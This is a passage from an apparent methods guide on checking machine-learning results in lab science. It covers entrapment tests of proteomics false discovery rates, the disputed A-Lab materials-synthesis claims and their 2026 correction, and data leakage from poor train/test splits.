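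Even halving the light can be worthwhile when filming living cells, because a clean film doesn't answer the biologist's question if the light is killing the cells. Gómez-de-Mariscal and colleagues recommend this use of deep learning for that reason. The biologist can film at low light, denoise the film to follow the cells, and take one long exposure of each field at the end, when damage no longer matters. Denoising a dim frame taken just before the long exposure and comparing the two checks the method on the study's own cells, in every dish, treated and untreated.

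## Identifying compounds and proteins from noisy spectra

Identification software can report a substance that was never in the sample, much as denoising software can add a nucleus that was never in the dish. The biologist may want to know which proteins the drug affects, or a chemist which compounds came out of a furnace. In both cases, an instrument records a pattern of peaks, and software searches a library for the best match. A large library usually contains something that fits fairly well even when the right answer is missing, and the final list shows a wrong match in the same way as a correct one.

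### From a spectrum to a protein

To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them up and weighs the fragments. Software compares the fragment masses with those expected for the peptides in a database of the organism's proteins. In data-dependent acquisition (DDA), the instrument breaks up the most abundant peptides one at a time. In data-independent acquisition (DIA), it breaks up everything within a range of masses together. DIA skips fewer peptides, but each spectrum can contain fragments of several peptides, which makes the peptides harder to tell apart.

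A match has many features, such as how many fragments agree and how closely their masses fit, and a trained model combines these into one score. *Benchmarking commonly used software suites and analysis workflows for DIA proteomics* (Lou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists the models behind several popular programs. DIA-NN uses a neural network, Spectronaut uses boosted decision trees and deep learning, and Skyline uses a linear model. Users need to know little about these models. According to DIA-NN's guide, an analysis takes several mouse clicks and no bioinformatics expertise.

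The software still has to decide which scores are good enough. For this it adds decoys to the database, which are false peptides made by shuffling or reversing the real sequences. The method assumes that a wrong match is at least as likely to land on a decoy as on a real peptide, or target. The number of decoys above a cut-off then estimates the number of wrong targets above it. With D decoys and T targets above the cut-off,

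estimated false discovery rate = (D + 1) / T

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The software picks the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimated rate within the chosen limit, usually 1%, and reports the targets above it. For example, 99 decoys and 10,000 targets above the cut-off give an estimate of exactly 1%, because the formula adds one to the number of decoys before dividing by the number of targets.

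The estimate is much less reliable for short lists. With 500 targets, a limit of 1% allows only four decoys, and that count could easily have been two or six by chance. Giai Gianetto's *Verifiable FDR Diagnostics for Proteomics* provides a free package, diagFDR, that checks whether enough decoys support the cut-off and whether wrong matches fall on decoys and targets equally often.

### How the estimate can go wrong

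The scoring model often learns from the same decoys that the software later counts to estimate the error rate. Suppose 200 wrong targets and 200 decoys would pass the cut-off. If the model memorises half of these decoys and gives them low scores, only 100 remain, and the software reports half the true error rate. Developers try to prevent this data leakage by training on one part of the data and scoring another. But Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, point out that several spectra can come from the same peptide. If some are in the training part and others in the scoring part, the leakage remains.

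Combining results can also raise the error rate. Say ten runs of the instrument each report 5,000 peptides, of which 1% are wrong. If the same 4,950 correct peptides turn up every time, but each run has a different 50 wrong ones, the merged list has 500 wrong peptides out of 5,450, or 9%. diagFDR's *DIA-NN diagnostics from report.parquet* warns that error estimates for single runs and for a whole experiment are not interchangeable. In its ready-made protein tables, DIA-NN applies a 1% error limit to the experiment as a whole and a 5% limit to each run. The tables are therefore weaker evidence that a protein is present in a particular sample than that it is present somewhere in the experiment.

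The error rate also rises when the software infers proteins from peptides. Suppose a list has 9,900 correct peptides from 2,000 proteins, and 100 wrong peptides that each point to a different protein that isn't in the sample. Then 1% of the peptides are wrong, but nearly 5% of the proteins are (100 of 2,100). The software therefore needs to estimate the error rate for proteins separately.

### Adding proteins that cannot be there

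Users can test these estimates with entrapment. They add peptides to the database that cannot be in the sample, taken from an unrelated species or made by shuffling sequences. Unlike decoys, these peptides are not labeled as false, so the software treats them as ordinary targets. Any entrapment peptides it reports are false discoveries.

Let E be the number of entrapment peptides reported, T the number of original targets reported, and r the size of the entrapment database divided by the size of the original one. Counting only the errors that the user can see gives

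lower bound = E / (T + E)

Other wrong matches will have landed on original targets, where nobody can see them. If wrong matches fall evenly across both databases, each entrapment hit implies another 1/r wrong matches among the targets, so

combined estimate = E(1 + 1/r) / (T + E)

Suppose the software reports 10,000 peptides at a stated error rate of 1%, and 150 of them come from an entrapment database with r = 1. The lower bound is 1.5% and the combined estimate is 3.0%. Even the lower bound is above 1%, so the stated rate is too low. With 80 entrapment hits, the two figures would be 0.8% and 1.6%, and the test would be inconclusive. With 40 hits, they would be 0.4% and 0.8%, which supports the stated rate.

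The combined estimate tends to be too high because many of the original targets are in the sample and cannot be false discoveries. Wen and colleagues developed a paired estimate, which pairs each target with its own shuffled entrapment sequence. An entrapment hit counts once if its target scored at least as well, twice if its target missed the cut-off, and three times if its target passed with a lower score. The total is again divided by T + E. On a mixture of 18 known proteins, where a well-established DDA program should control its errors, the paired estimate stayed very close to the claimed rate and the combined estimate was above it.

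Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses and judged only three valid, none of them for DIA. A common mistake was to use the lower bound on the error rate as proof that the software worked. For example, Lou and colleagues added plant peptides to a database for mouse and yeast samples. Fewer than 1.5% of the proteins that DIA-NN and Spectronaut reported were from the plant. Lou and colleagues considered this adequate, but the real error rate could have been about twice as high with r = 1, and higher still with the smaller plant databases they also tried.

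### What the test found

Wen and colleagues ran DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten DIA datasets and a third program, EncyclopeDIA, on four of them. All three claimed an error rate of 1%. The table shows on how many datasets the test supported that claim. (A precursor is a peptide with a particular electric charge.)

| Program and level | Supported | Inconclusive | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN, precursors | 1 | 8 | 1 |
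| DIA-NN, proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut, precursors | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut, proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA, peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA, proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Most of the excesses were small. On ordinary samples, DIA-NN's protein error rate was at most about 2.6%. EncyclopeDIA did worst on proteins, with an error rate of 6.7% to 9.1% on one human dataset. DIA-NN and Spectronaut did worst on single cells, which contain very little protein. DIA-NN's precursor error rate there was 2.3% to 4.7%, and Spectronaut's was 3.8% to 7.6%.

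Wen and colleagues tightened DIA-NN's cut-off until the paired estimate reached 1%. For datasets with an estimated error rate of 1% to 2%, the original lists were at most 6.7% longer than the tightened ones. For single cells, the original list of precursors was 48% longer, so the stricter cut-off removed about a third of it. Such differences also distort comparisons between programs, because one that underestimates its errors will report more proteins than one that estimates them correctly.

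A trained scoring model alone does not explain the problem. Wen and colleagues also tested four DDA programs on human cells. All four had error rates close to the claimed 1%, even though three of them used machine learning to rank their matches.

Critics object that testing a program with shuffled peptides is circular if the program already uses shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues accept that this has some merit but reply that the lower bound depends only on the entrapment peptides being absent from the sample. This defends their negative findings well, since those rest mostly on the lower bound, but it gives less reason to trust a program that passes. Shuffled peptides cannot reveal confusion between two real peptides with nearly identical spectra, so a program could pass and still make that mistake often. Peptides from another species have a different weakness, since they may contaminate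 the sample. Biognosys, which makes Spectronaut, also warns in *Systematic Assessment of Entrapment Approaches in DIA Proteomics FDR Validation* that a badly built entrapment set can make software look better or worse than it is.

DIA-NN has changed since 2024, although its developers did not present the changes as a reply to the study. According to the release notes, version 1.9.2 (October 2024) added an optional mode that limits the effect of overfitting on the error estimate to a factor of two, but 99% of datasets do not normally need it. Version 2.0 (January 2025) introduced new decoys and a new neural network. The current guide covers version 2.5.1, so the figures in the table may no longer apply. Users can test new versions of DIA-NN and two other workflows with ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, an early-stage public benchmark built on Wen and colleagues' method. However, it covers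 only precursors, and the failures were more common for proteins.

### Forty-one new materials in seventeen days

Chemists identify crystals with X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. The angles of the peaks depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on the types of atoms and their positions. To test whether a compound is present, chemists use Rietveld refinement. A program calculates the pattern for a proposed crystal structure and adjusts the spacing of the atoms, the widths of the peaks and other quantities until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

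In November 2023, a team led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products. The team had given it 58 target compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of them in 17 days, and described the materials as "novel" in its title. The corrected version is Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

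The A-Lab identified its products in two steps. First, a neural network chose between the target and known compounds of the same elements. The A-Lab had no measured pattern for any target, so the team calculated one from each predicted structure. They trained the network on 200 simulated patterns per compound, with distortions such as strain and impurity peaks. For each measured pattern, the software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and chose the compound that came up most often. A second program then ran a Rietveld refinement, choosing its steps to make the calculated and measured patterns agree. If the fit was poor, a person took over.

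The team included specialists in both materials science and machine learning, and Szymanski had helped develop the identification method, so the dispute that followed was not about outsiders misusing a ready-made tool.

### The case against the A-Lab

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They examined all 43 compounds that the original paper counted as full or partial successes, including two made with human help. They counted four kinds of problem among the 36 full successes, some of which had more than one.

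| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of metal atoms | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common problem involves disorder. Many crystals contain two metals that can swap places. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two share positions at random. The database of predictions contained only ordered structures, because the calculations cannot easily handle disorder. Leeman and colleagues argue that about two thirds of the full successes were probably already known disordered compounds.

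One of the clearest examples is Mg₃NiO₄, which the team made with human help. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, and the measured pattern had none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form disordered mixtures in any proportion, and the size of the repeating unit shrinks steadily as the share of nickel rises, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, so

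share of nickel = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The product had the intended composition, with nickel making up one in four of its metal atoms, but it was an ordinary member of a family that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians.

For another compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the decisive peak would have been at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so no analysis of them could have found it.

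A good overall fit does not rule out such mistakes. A missing small peak barely changes the total mismatch, even if the whole claim depends on it. Ordered structures are also often less symmetrical, so the program has more quantities to adjust, which makes a close fit easier.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that three of the 58 targets had probably been made as predicted, and other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The Leeman group's own fits are limited because they relied on data traced from the published graphs, and the group does not call its alternatives definitive.

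### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he conceded that a person could refine the A-Lab's data better than the software had. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and gave further data to support the identifications. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who was not involved, told the magazine the approach was very interesting and deserved high-level publication, but agreed that the software had failed to recognise that atoms can substitute for one another.

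The formal correction came in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) write that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then refined all the patterns by hand, checked whether known compounds could explain them, and compared the fits. They upheld 36 of the 40 identifications and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

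The critics were right about novelty, and the paper no longer claims it. The identifications are harder to judge. Szymanski and colleagues, who had the original measurements, report that in all 36 cases the fit was satisfactory only if it included the target. But they count a target as made if the product is either the ordered crystal or a partially disordered version of it. They argue that this is reasonable because the calculations can only represent ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Both sides agree about the composition of Mg₃NiO₄, but it counts as a success only if disordered versions are accepted. The figure of 36 out of 40 is therefore good evidence that the A-Lab can make compounds with an intended composition and basic structure, but it does not show that the predicted arrangements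 of atoms exist.

### Testing the rivals

The A-Lab's manual check came after publication, but a chemist can make the same comparison before claiming anything. The chemist first lists the alternatives to the expected answer, including the starting materials, known compounds of the same elements, disordered versions of the target and likely contaminants. The chemist then looks for a peak that the target should produce and an alternative should not, and makes sure that the scan covers it. If the alternative fits about as well with fewer adjustable quantities, it is the better explanation.

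Software can now do much of this. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the same Berkeley group that searches for combinations of up to five compounds and lists all those that fit well. For example, a heated mixture of chromium and manganese oxides gave two candidates with nearly the same pattern. The measured spacing lay between theirs, which suggested an intermediate composition. A program that reported only the best match would have hidden this ambiguity.

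Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 powders they had mixed themselves, so they knew the answers. It identified every compound, with no false additions, in 18 of the powders from two-minute scans and in all 20 from eight-minute scans. Jade, a widely used commercial program, got 16 and 18 right. On 20 real reaction products, a human expert could account for every peak in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7. But the expert had seen Dara's suggestions, and accounting for every peak does not prove that the compounds are right. A shortcut in Dara's search caused its one extra failure. A minor peak of the main product coincided with a peak of the correct second compound, so the program gave that compound low priority and chose another form of it.

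These checks are still needed when a language model does the whole analysis. *AutoXRD* (2026) tested ten recent models on diffraction problems and found that those able to diagnose a problem often could not carry out the analysis reliably on their own.

When two candidates have almost identical patterns, the chemist needs another kind of measurement. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition of any new material. This works best on pure samples, since a mixture gives only an average. Composition would not have shown whether the atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ were ordered, though, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same atoms in the same proportions.

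### Counting known absentees

When the software produces a long list of names, entrapment can estimate how many are wrong, whereas testing rivals protects only a single claim. A chemist who analyses hundreds of powders could use entrapment by adding compounds to the library that contain elements not put in the furnace. Suppose the chemist adds as many compounds as the library already held (r = 1), and the software reports 300 compounds, 12 of them from the added set. The lower bound on the share of wrong names is then 4%, and the combined estimate is 8%. The added compounds must be about as complex as the plausible ones, or wrong matches will land on them less often. If the software uses a trained network, the network must be trained on the added compounds in the same way as on the others.

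This test would have missed the A-Lab's most common problem. A library full of impossible compounds shows how often the software picks a name at random, but not how often it confuses an ordered crystal with its disordered version. Shuffled peptides have the same blind spot for real peptides with similar spectra. The two checks therefore complement each other. (Classifiers need known absentees too, in the form of negative controls, which a later section covers.)

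For the drug experiment, the biologist can build an entrapment database with FDRBench, a free program from Wen and colleagues, and search it with the same settings as the real analysis. The error rate is worth calculating separately for peptides and proteins, and for treated and untreated cells, because a drug that reduces the amount of protein in the sample also weakens the spectra. If the software reports an error rate of 1% but the paired estimate is 3%, the biologist can lower the software's limit to, say, 0.3% and test again.

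Even if the 1% error rate is correct, a list of 5,000 proteins will contain about 50 false identifications. A protein that is unexpected in these cells is more likely to be one of them than a protein that every cell contains. If the paper's main claim depends on an unexpected protein, the biologist should look for it with a different method, such as an antibody, or compare the peptide's spectrum with that of a synthetic copy.

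## Splitting data so that the test is fair

If no pretrained model counts the treated nuclei well enough, the biologist will have to fine-tune one on some of the marked images from the experiment and test it on the rest. A careless split can give a useless model an almost perfect test score, and the biologist won't be able to tell from the output.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of data leakage, which they define as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that comes from how people collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. This relationship will be missing from the data that the scientific claim is about, so the test score is usually too high.

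| Type of leakage | Laboratory example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A microscopist scores a cell-finding model on the images that trained it. |
| Preprocessing on all the data | A chemist copies the spectra of a rare compound to balance the classes and splits afterwards, so the same spectrum lands on both sides. |
| Feature selection on all the data | A geneticist uses every sample to pick the 50 genes that differ most between sick and healthy people, then trains and tests a classifier on those genes. |
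| Duplicates | A laboratory merges two public image collections that share some photographs. |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from records that list blood-pressure drugs. |
| Temporal leakage | An engineer tests whether a model can predict a spectrometer's faults in March after training it on logs up to December. |
| Related samples on both sides | A pathologist predicts mutations from tissue images, with images of the same patient in training and test. |
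| Unrepresentative test set | A team tests an autism classifier after removing the borderline cases. |

Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) argue in *Don't Push the Button!* that the last type isn't leakage. A test set without borderline cases gives a misleading score, but no information has passed from the test data to the model, so they call this evaluation bias. They say the same about trying many models and reporting the best test score, which other researchers count as leakage. A better split fixes many kinds of leakage, but it can't restore borderline cases that nobody kept.

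In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. That still seems to be the latest count, since *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) gives the same total. The total is a lower bound because most of the reviews behind it checked only the papers' text, not their code. It also doesn't show how common leakage is overall. Reviews on the list found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, 23 of 41 genomics papers and 42 of 59 molecular biology papers.

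Apicella and colleagues suspect that easy tools are part of the cause, because people can now "push the button" without knowing what the software does with their data. Suppose a program cuts each image into tiles and sets aside a random tenth of the tiles for testing. Neighbouring tiles from the same image end up in both the training and test sets, and the user sees only an excellent score. The argument is plausible, but knowing how to program is not enough protection, since one review on the running list found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers on computer security.

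### Fifty patients and two thousand slices

Suppose a team wants to recognise a disease from brain scans of 50 patients, with 40 images, called slices, per patient. It shuffles the 2,000 slices, trains a network on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. On average, each patient has 32 slices in training and 8 in the test, so every patient in the test almost certainly appears in training too. The network can then get almost every test slice right by recognising individual skulls, without having learned anything about the disease.

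If the team splits by patient instead, it trains on 40 people and tests on the other 10. There are still 400 test slices. With 80% of them right, the usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 4 percentage points

But if all the slices of one patient carry the same information, the network is right or wrong about whole patients, and the test has only 10 independent cases:

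1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 25 percentage points

That formula is crude for so few cases, since 80% plus 25 points is more than 100%. An exact calculation for 8 right out of 10 gives a range of 44% to 97%. Real slices are not perfect copies of each other, but if errors in the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, 400 slices are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones, using the correction from the section on reference sets. The margin is then still 18 points.

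Cross-validation makes better use of so few patients. In the five-fold version, the team divides the patients into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. All 50 patients then contribute to the score, which reduces the margin of error to about 11 points.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how the wrong split affects test accuracy. They trained three networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using five-fold cross-validation, and changed only whether they split the data by person or by MRI slice. The table gives the range of test accuracy over the three networks.

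| Scans | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people (OASIS) | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people (OASIS) | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, 34 people | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS, 200 people with random labels | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For one network, the accuracy on 200 people fell from 94% when the data were split by slice to 66% when they were split by person. With fewer people, the accuracy fell for the split by person but stayed high for the split by slice. The true gap may be a little smaller than the table suggests, because the networks overfitted badly when the data were split by person, and better training might have raised those scores. For the last row, Yagis and colleagues assigned "patient" or "healthy" to each person at random, so there was nothing to learn about the disease. The split by slice still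 gave about 95%, so a score that high can come entirely from recognising people.

Splitting by slice explains at least one published result. An earlier study, whose code split the data this way, reported 96% accuracy on the same 200 people with the same type of network.

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. The 27 with a low risk of leakage, all of which confirmed that they had split by person, had a mean accuracy of 78.5%. The six with a high risk had a mean accuracy of 97.1%. The studies also differed in their data and methods, so this is weaker evidence than the direct comparison by Yagis and colleagues. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria: a split by person, a test on an independent dataset, and control for confounders such as age and scanner type.

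Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but this is weak evidence of rapid progress because the earlier period contains only three studies. A 2026 review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that about 31% of studies still used slices or patches of scans, and that few of the studies applying standard image networks to these reported splitting the data by person.

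The same mistake occurs whenever one subject supplies many measurements. According to *More slices, less truth*, papers on medical images usually report accuracy above 95% when they test on random images and 60% to 90% when they test on separate patients. Researchers who record electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) often cut each recording into segments a few seconds long, and segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reran two published network designs, one for Alzheimer's disease and one for epileptic seizures. In both cases, a random split of the segments strongly overestimated performance on new people. They also surveyed 63 deep-learning studies of EEG, most of which had split the data by segment.

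### Choosing features with the answers in view

A study can split by person and still leak if an earlier step has used the test data. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) tested several such steps on brain scans in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connections per person. From these they predicted age, a score on a reasoning test, and attention problems. Before training, they kept only the 5% of connections most related to the quantity they were predicting.

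If that selection uses everybody, including the people in the test, the model can seem to predict attention even when no connection is related to it. In a sample of 500 people, the measured correlations would still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045, and the strongest 5% would exceed about 0.09. These correlations are coincidences, but the test people's data helped produce them, so they hold for the test people too. A model that adds up some 1,800 of them will predict the test people's scores fairly well, but will fail on anyone else.

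The table shows results for one dataset of 424 to 605 young people. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and true values in an analysis without leaks, and the other rows show how much each leak changed that correlation.

| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections selected using everybody | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
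| 20% of people included twice | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Family members on both sides | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Differences between sites corrected using everybody | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Covariates removed using everybody | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leakage distorted the results most where the real effect was weakest. Age leaves such a clear trace in the brain that the model could predict it almost as well without the coincidences, but its predictions of attention problems depended almost entirely on them. Leakage is therefore most likely to mislead a scientist who is looking for a new and probably weak effect. The last row shows that leakage can also lower a score, and so hide a real effect.

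Families had a small effect because most people in the dataset had no relatives in it. In a group made up entirely of twins from another dataset, splitting pairs between training and test raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. The effects were much less predictable in small samples. In one comparison with 100 people, the change caused by family leakage ranged from −0.34 to +0.25.

Rosenblatt and colleagues think that selecting features on all the data is probably rare, but a single paper with this error can be widely cited. They mention a 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, which had been cited 254 times. After other researchers corrected the feature selection, the model had no predictive power, and the paper has since been retracted.

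The problem appears to be common in research on depression. A meta-analysis had pooled studies that predict whether a patient will respond to treatment, and concluded that brain scans predict better than clinical data. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) read the underlying papers for *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*. In at least 20 of the MRI studies (45%) and five of the clinical ones (38%), the researchers appeared to have used the whole dataset to find variables that differed between responders and non-responders, then trained and tested a model on those variables.

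The meta-analysis measured performance by the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a model predicts a response for patients who responded, divided by the same odds for patients who did not. Without the suspect studies, the logarithm fell from 2.53 to 2.02 for MRI and from 1.62 to 1.32 for clinical data. For a model that is equally accurate on responders and non-responders, this corresponds to accuracy falling from 78% to 73% for MRI and from 69% to 66% for clinical data. MRI kept most of its lead, but the evidence for the lead became marginal (p = 0.04). Averaging across studies doesn't remove this kind of leakage, because it pushes the scores in one direction.

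### Which leaks are large

Scaling all the data before splitting them changed the AUC by 0.000 on average across the 2,047 tabular datasets that Roth tested, although textbooks often warn against it. In these datasets, each row is a case and each column a feature. To scale a feature, a program subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation. If it calculates these from every row, the test rows slightly influence the training data. Roth measured the effect by running a clean five-fold cross-validation and a leaky one on each dataset and comparing their AUCs. The effect is small because adding or removing ten or a hundred rows barely changes an average, and scaling doesn't use the values the model is trained to predict.

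Steps that do use the test answers had larger effects. Choosing the best of ten models by test score added 0.040. Many models start from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045. Replacing each category, such as a hospital, with the average outcome of its cases, including test cases, added 0.021. Stopping training when the test score peaked added 0.008.

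Choosing a model by its test score inflates that score. If ten models are each right 80% of the time and are tested on 100 independent cases, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten scores will be about 86%, or 1.5 standard deviations above the true 80%. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the inflation smaller.

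The two largest figures need some qualification. Roth compared the best of ten models with one picked at random, so part of the 0.040 is a real difference in quality, which model selection is meant to find. Roth estimates that about 90% of the 0.040 is chance in a dataset of typical size (about 1,900 rows), but that looks too high. In datasets of 5,000 rows or more, where the effect of seeds had almost vanished, choosing a model still gained between 0.035 and 0.039. Unless models differ much less on smaller datasets, a good part of the 0.040 must be real there too. In a second experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed.

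The ranking may also fail to carry over to a microscopist's data, as Roth acknowledges. The experiments treated rows as independent, but when several rows come from one patient, a random split contaminates even the "clean" analysis. Public datasets usually have their identity columns removed, so Roth could test a split by group on only one, a dataset of clicks on advertisements. The effect there was 0.01, compared with the 28 points of accuracy that Yagis and colleagues found with brain slices. The main experiments also used no neural networks, which can memorise individual cases well, and a typical dataset had only 18 features. In 49 datasets with many features relative to their number of rows, selecting features before the split added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10.

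Even preprocessing can do harm, as filling in missing values did in the civil-war studies. The safest conclusion from Roth's result is that scaling the data too early doesn't by itself make a published paper worthless.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Researchers often report a cross-validated score with a 95% interval calculated from the spread between folds. Suppose five folds give AUCs of 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.038. The usual calculation is

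0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.038 / √5, or about 0.77 to 0.83

Dividing by √5 treats the five folds as independent experiments, but any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their data. Roth set aside half of each dataset, ran cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the interval contained the model's score on the held-out half. It did in only 55% of cases, and no more often with larger datasets.

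Part of this shortfall arises because the score on the held-out half also has a sampling error. If that error is as large as the error in cross-validation, even a perfect 95% interval would contain the score only 83% of the time. So the usual interval is too narrow, but probably by less than the 55% figure suggests. Roth recommends not dividing by √5. In the example, this widens the interval to 0.73–0.87, and in Roth's test such intervals contained the held-out score about 87% of the time.

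With grouped data, each fold must consist of whole patients or dishes, or the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. Repeating the cross-validation with different random divisions also helps, because a single lucky division can make a small study's results look too good. Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend at least 100 repetitions and use the median. Repetition reduces the effect of chance in how the data are divided, but not the uncertainty from having few patients.

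### Making the split

How to split the data depends on what the biologist wants to claim. Suppose the biologist has grown 24 dishes, six a week for four weeks, and wants to claim that the fine-tuned model will work in future weeks. The independent unit is the week, so a fair test is to train the model on three weeks and test it on the fourth. To claim that it works in other laboratories, the biologist would need images from other laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence Research for Complex Biological Systems*, a 2026 editorial, lists the specimen, the person who collected it, the batch, the site, the patient and the biological replicate as things that can make observations dependent on each other. When several apply, it is safest to split by the largest grouping that the claim must extend beyond.

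A narrower claim allows an easier split. If the biologist only wants to count the remaining nuclei in these same 24 dishes, the model can be trained on some images from every dish and tested on others. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly make this exception, because the test then matches the claim. The training and test images must still be separate photographs, not overlapping crops of the same one.

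Near-copies of a protein or other molecule in both the training and test sets make the test unfair, just as records from one patient in both sets would, but molecules have no patient number to group them by. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes a program that splits such data so that similar molecules tend to stay in the same set.

The biologist should split the data before doing anything else to it, save a list of the dishes in each set, and check that no dish is in more than one set, which takes a minute. Cutting images into tiles and making rotated or brightened copies come after the split. Every step that learns from the data also comes after it, including scaling, filling in missing values, selecting features and choosing settings. In cross-validation, the software has to repeat all of these steps from scratch for each fold, using only that fold's training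 data.

Choosing settings requires a second split inside the first, a method called nested cross-validation. For each of the five outer folds, the software divides the training data into five inner folds, compares the settings on those, retrains with the best one and only then scores the outer fold. With ten settings to compare, this takes 5 × 5 × 10 + 5 = 255 training runs, which is easy for a random forest but too slow for most large networks. For those networks, the software has to compare settings on a single validation set instead, also split by dish or week.

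Splitting the data can't remove an illegitimate feature, so someone who knows the field has to check each input. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, a 2026 paper, advises fixing in advance when the model will make its prediction and what information will be available by then. Anything recorded later must be removed. Even an apparently meaningless input can give away the answer. Brookshire and colleagues recall a data-mining contest on breast cancer in which the patient's ID number predicted the disease, possibly because the organisers had combined records from different institutions.

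Splitting the data also can't make the test fair if the pretrained model's developers trained it on some of the same people or images. Apicella and colleagues count this as leakage specific to transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained on other data.

The test set should be used only once, at the end. If the biologist changes the model because of a disappointing score, the test set has become a validation set, and she needs new dishes to get a fair score. Writing down the planned analysis beforehand makes it easier to resist testing again. The best final check is an experiment carried out after the model is finished, because its images can't have leaked into any earlier step. Few researchers do this. Only seven of the 44 Alzheimer's studies tested their model on an independent dataset.

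### Training on false labels

Yagis and colleagues' experiment with random labels can also serve as a general test. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, call their version a proof by contradiction. They address studies with thousands of cells or spectra from only a handful of patients, mice or bacterial strains. The researcher shuffles the labels between whole strains, so that all cells of one strain still share a label, then retrains the model and scores it against the false labels. After many shuffles,

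p = number of labellings that score at least as well as the true one / number of labellings tried

If the model does about as well with false labels, its accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything about the true ones.

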